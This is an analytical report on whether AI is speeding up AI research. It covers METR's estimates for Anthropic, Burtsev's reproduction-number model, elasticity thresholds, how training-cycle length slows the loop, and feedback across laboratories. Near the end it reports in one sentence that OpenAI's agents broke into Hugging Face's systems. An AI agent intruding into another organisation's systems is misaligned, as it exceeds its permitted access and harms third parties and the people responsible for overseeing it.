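The result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times.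 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that were not yet public.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 2 suggests that engineers' sense of their own productivity would be a misleading way to judge a self-improvement loop.

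Others had proposed different causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But such models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He suspected that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain Mythos's strength. METR's later evidence counts against that explanation for Anthropic's progress as a whole.

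### Gain and rising difficulty

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the loop need not be self-amplifying. In symbols, Burtsev's reproduction number, which must exceed 1 for gains to compound, is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain left after review, testing and integration, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Anthropic's code-review queue lowers $\chi$. If agents wrote twice as much code but reviewers could accept no more than before, $\chi$ would halve, cancelling the gain.

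In one of Burtsev's simulations, $\mathcal{R}$ stays below 1 throughout, yet AI reaches his threshold for human-level ability after about 21 years instead of 24. Feedback can therefore speed up research without sustaining itself. In his most explosive simulation, $\mathcal{R}$ rises well above 1 and AI reaches the same threshold in 4.5 years. Burtsev chose the inputs to show the effects of different assumptions, and nobody has measured $a$ or $\sigma$ well enough to tell which simulation is more realistic.

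*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, states its threshold for exponential growth as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a rise in AI ability from 100 to 110 makes the next year's progress 10% larger, the elasticity is 1 and growth stays exponential. If it makes progress only 5% larger, the next gain is 10.5 points, but the growth rate falls from 10% to about 9.5%. A laboratory could therefore report larger gains every year and still fall short of the threshold.

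Rising difficulty can also end a period of amplification. In Burtsev's main simulations, $\sigma$ starts at 2 and reaches 10 when AI has covered 80% of the distance to the limit of the current research approach, so the realized gain $\chi a$ would have to grow fivefold to keep $\mathcal{R}$ constant. A new kind of architecture or training method could move the limit and restart the process. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

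### How a longer training run slows the loop

An improvement affects the next round of research only after a laboratory has trained, tested and deployed a model that contains it. When research itself is very fast, this delay sets the speed of the loop. In that case, the effect of an improvement grows at a rate of about

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the whole cycle. Each cycle multiplies the effect by $\mathcal{R}$, however long the cycle takes.

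Suppose two laboratories both gain 10 points in their first cycle, and each later gain is 1.2 times the one before. In each cycle, both spend two months on research, but one needs four months for training and deployment and the other needs ten.

| | Shorter training run | Longer training run |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | 6 months | 12 months |
| Cycles in three years | 6 | 3 |
| Gain in the last cycle | 24.9 points | 14.4 points |
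| Total gain after three years | 99 points | 36 points |

The laboratory with the longer run gains as much from each cycle as the other laboratory but ends up with little more than a third of the progress. It would also benefit less if AI made the research ten times as fast, because its cycle would shrink by only 15%, compared with 30% for the shorter cycle.

The length of each training run does not affect whether the total gain has a limit. If the first gain were 10 points and each later gain were 0.8 times the one before, both laboratories would approach a total gain of 50 points, though the slower one would take longer. Slow or expensive retraining can therefore delay a self-amplifying loop without stopping it, unless the extra time or expense also reduces the gain from each cycle.

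Safety measures can lengthen the cycle too. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. If the pause delayed all other work, it would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 8%. But some research can continue on other models. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models for the affected kind of training fell by 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class models had lost.

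### Loops that run through several laboratories

Measurements from one laboratory can miss feedback that passes through others. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so that each one's improvements would fade in isolation. If each laboratory's advances also reach the other with a strength of 0.4, the pair's reproduction number is 1.1 and their improvements reinforce one another. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that are each below the threshold of 1 form a self-amplifying system through shared methods, tools and staff.

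The size of this transfer is unknown, but Anthropic evidently takes it seriously. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."
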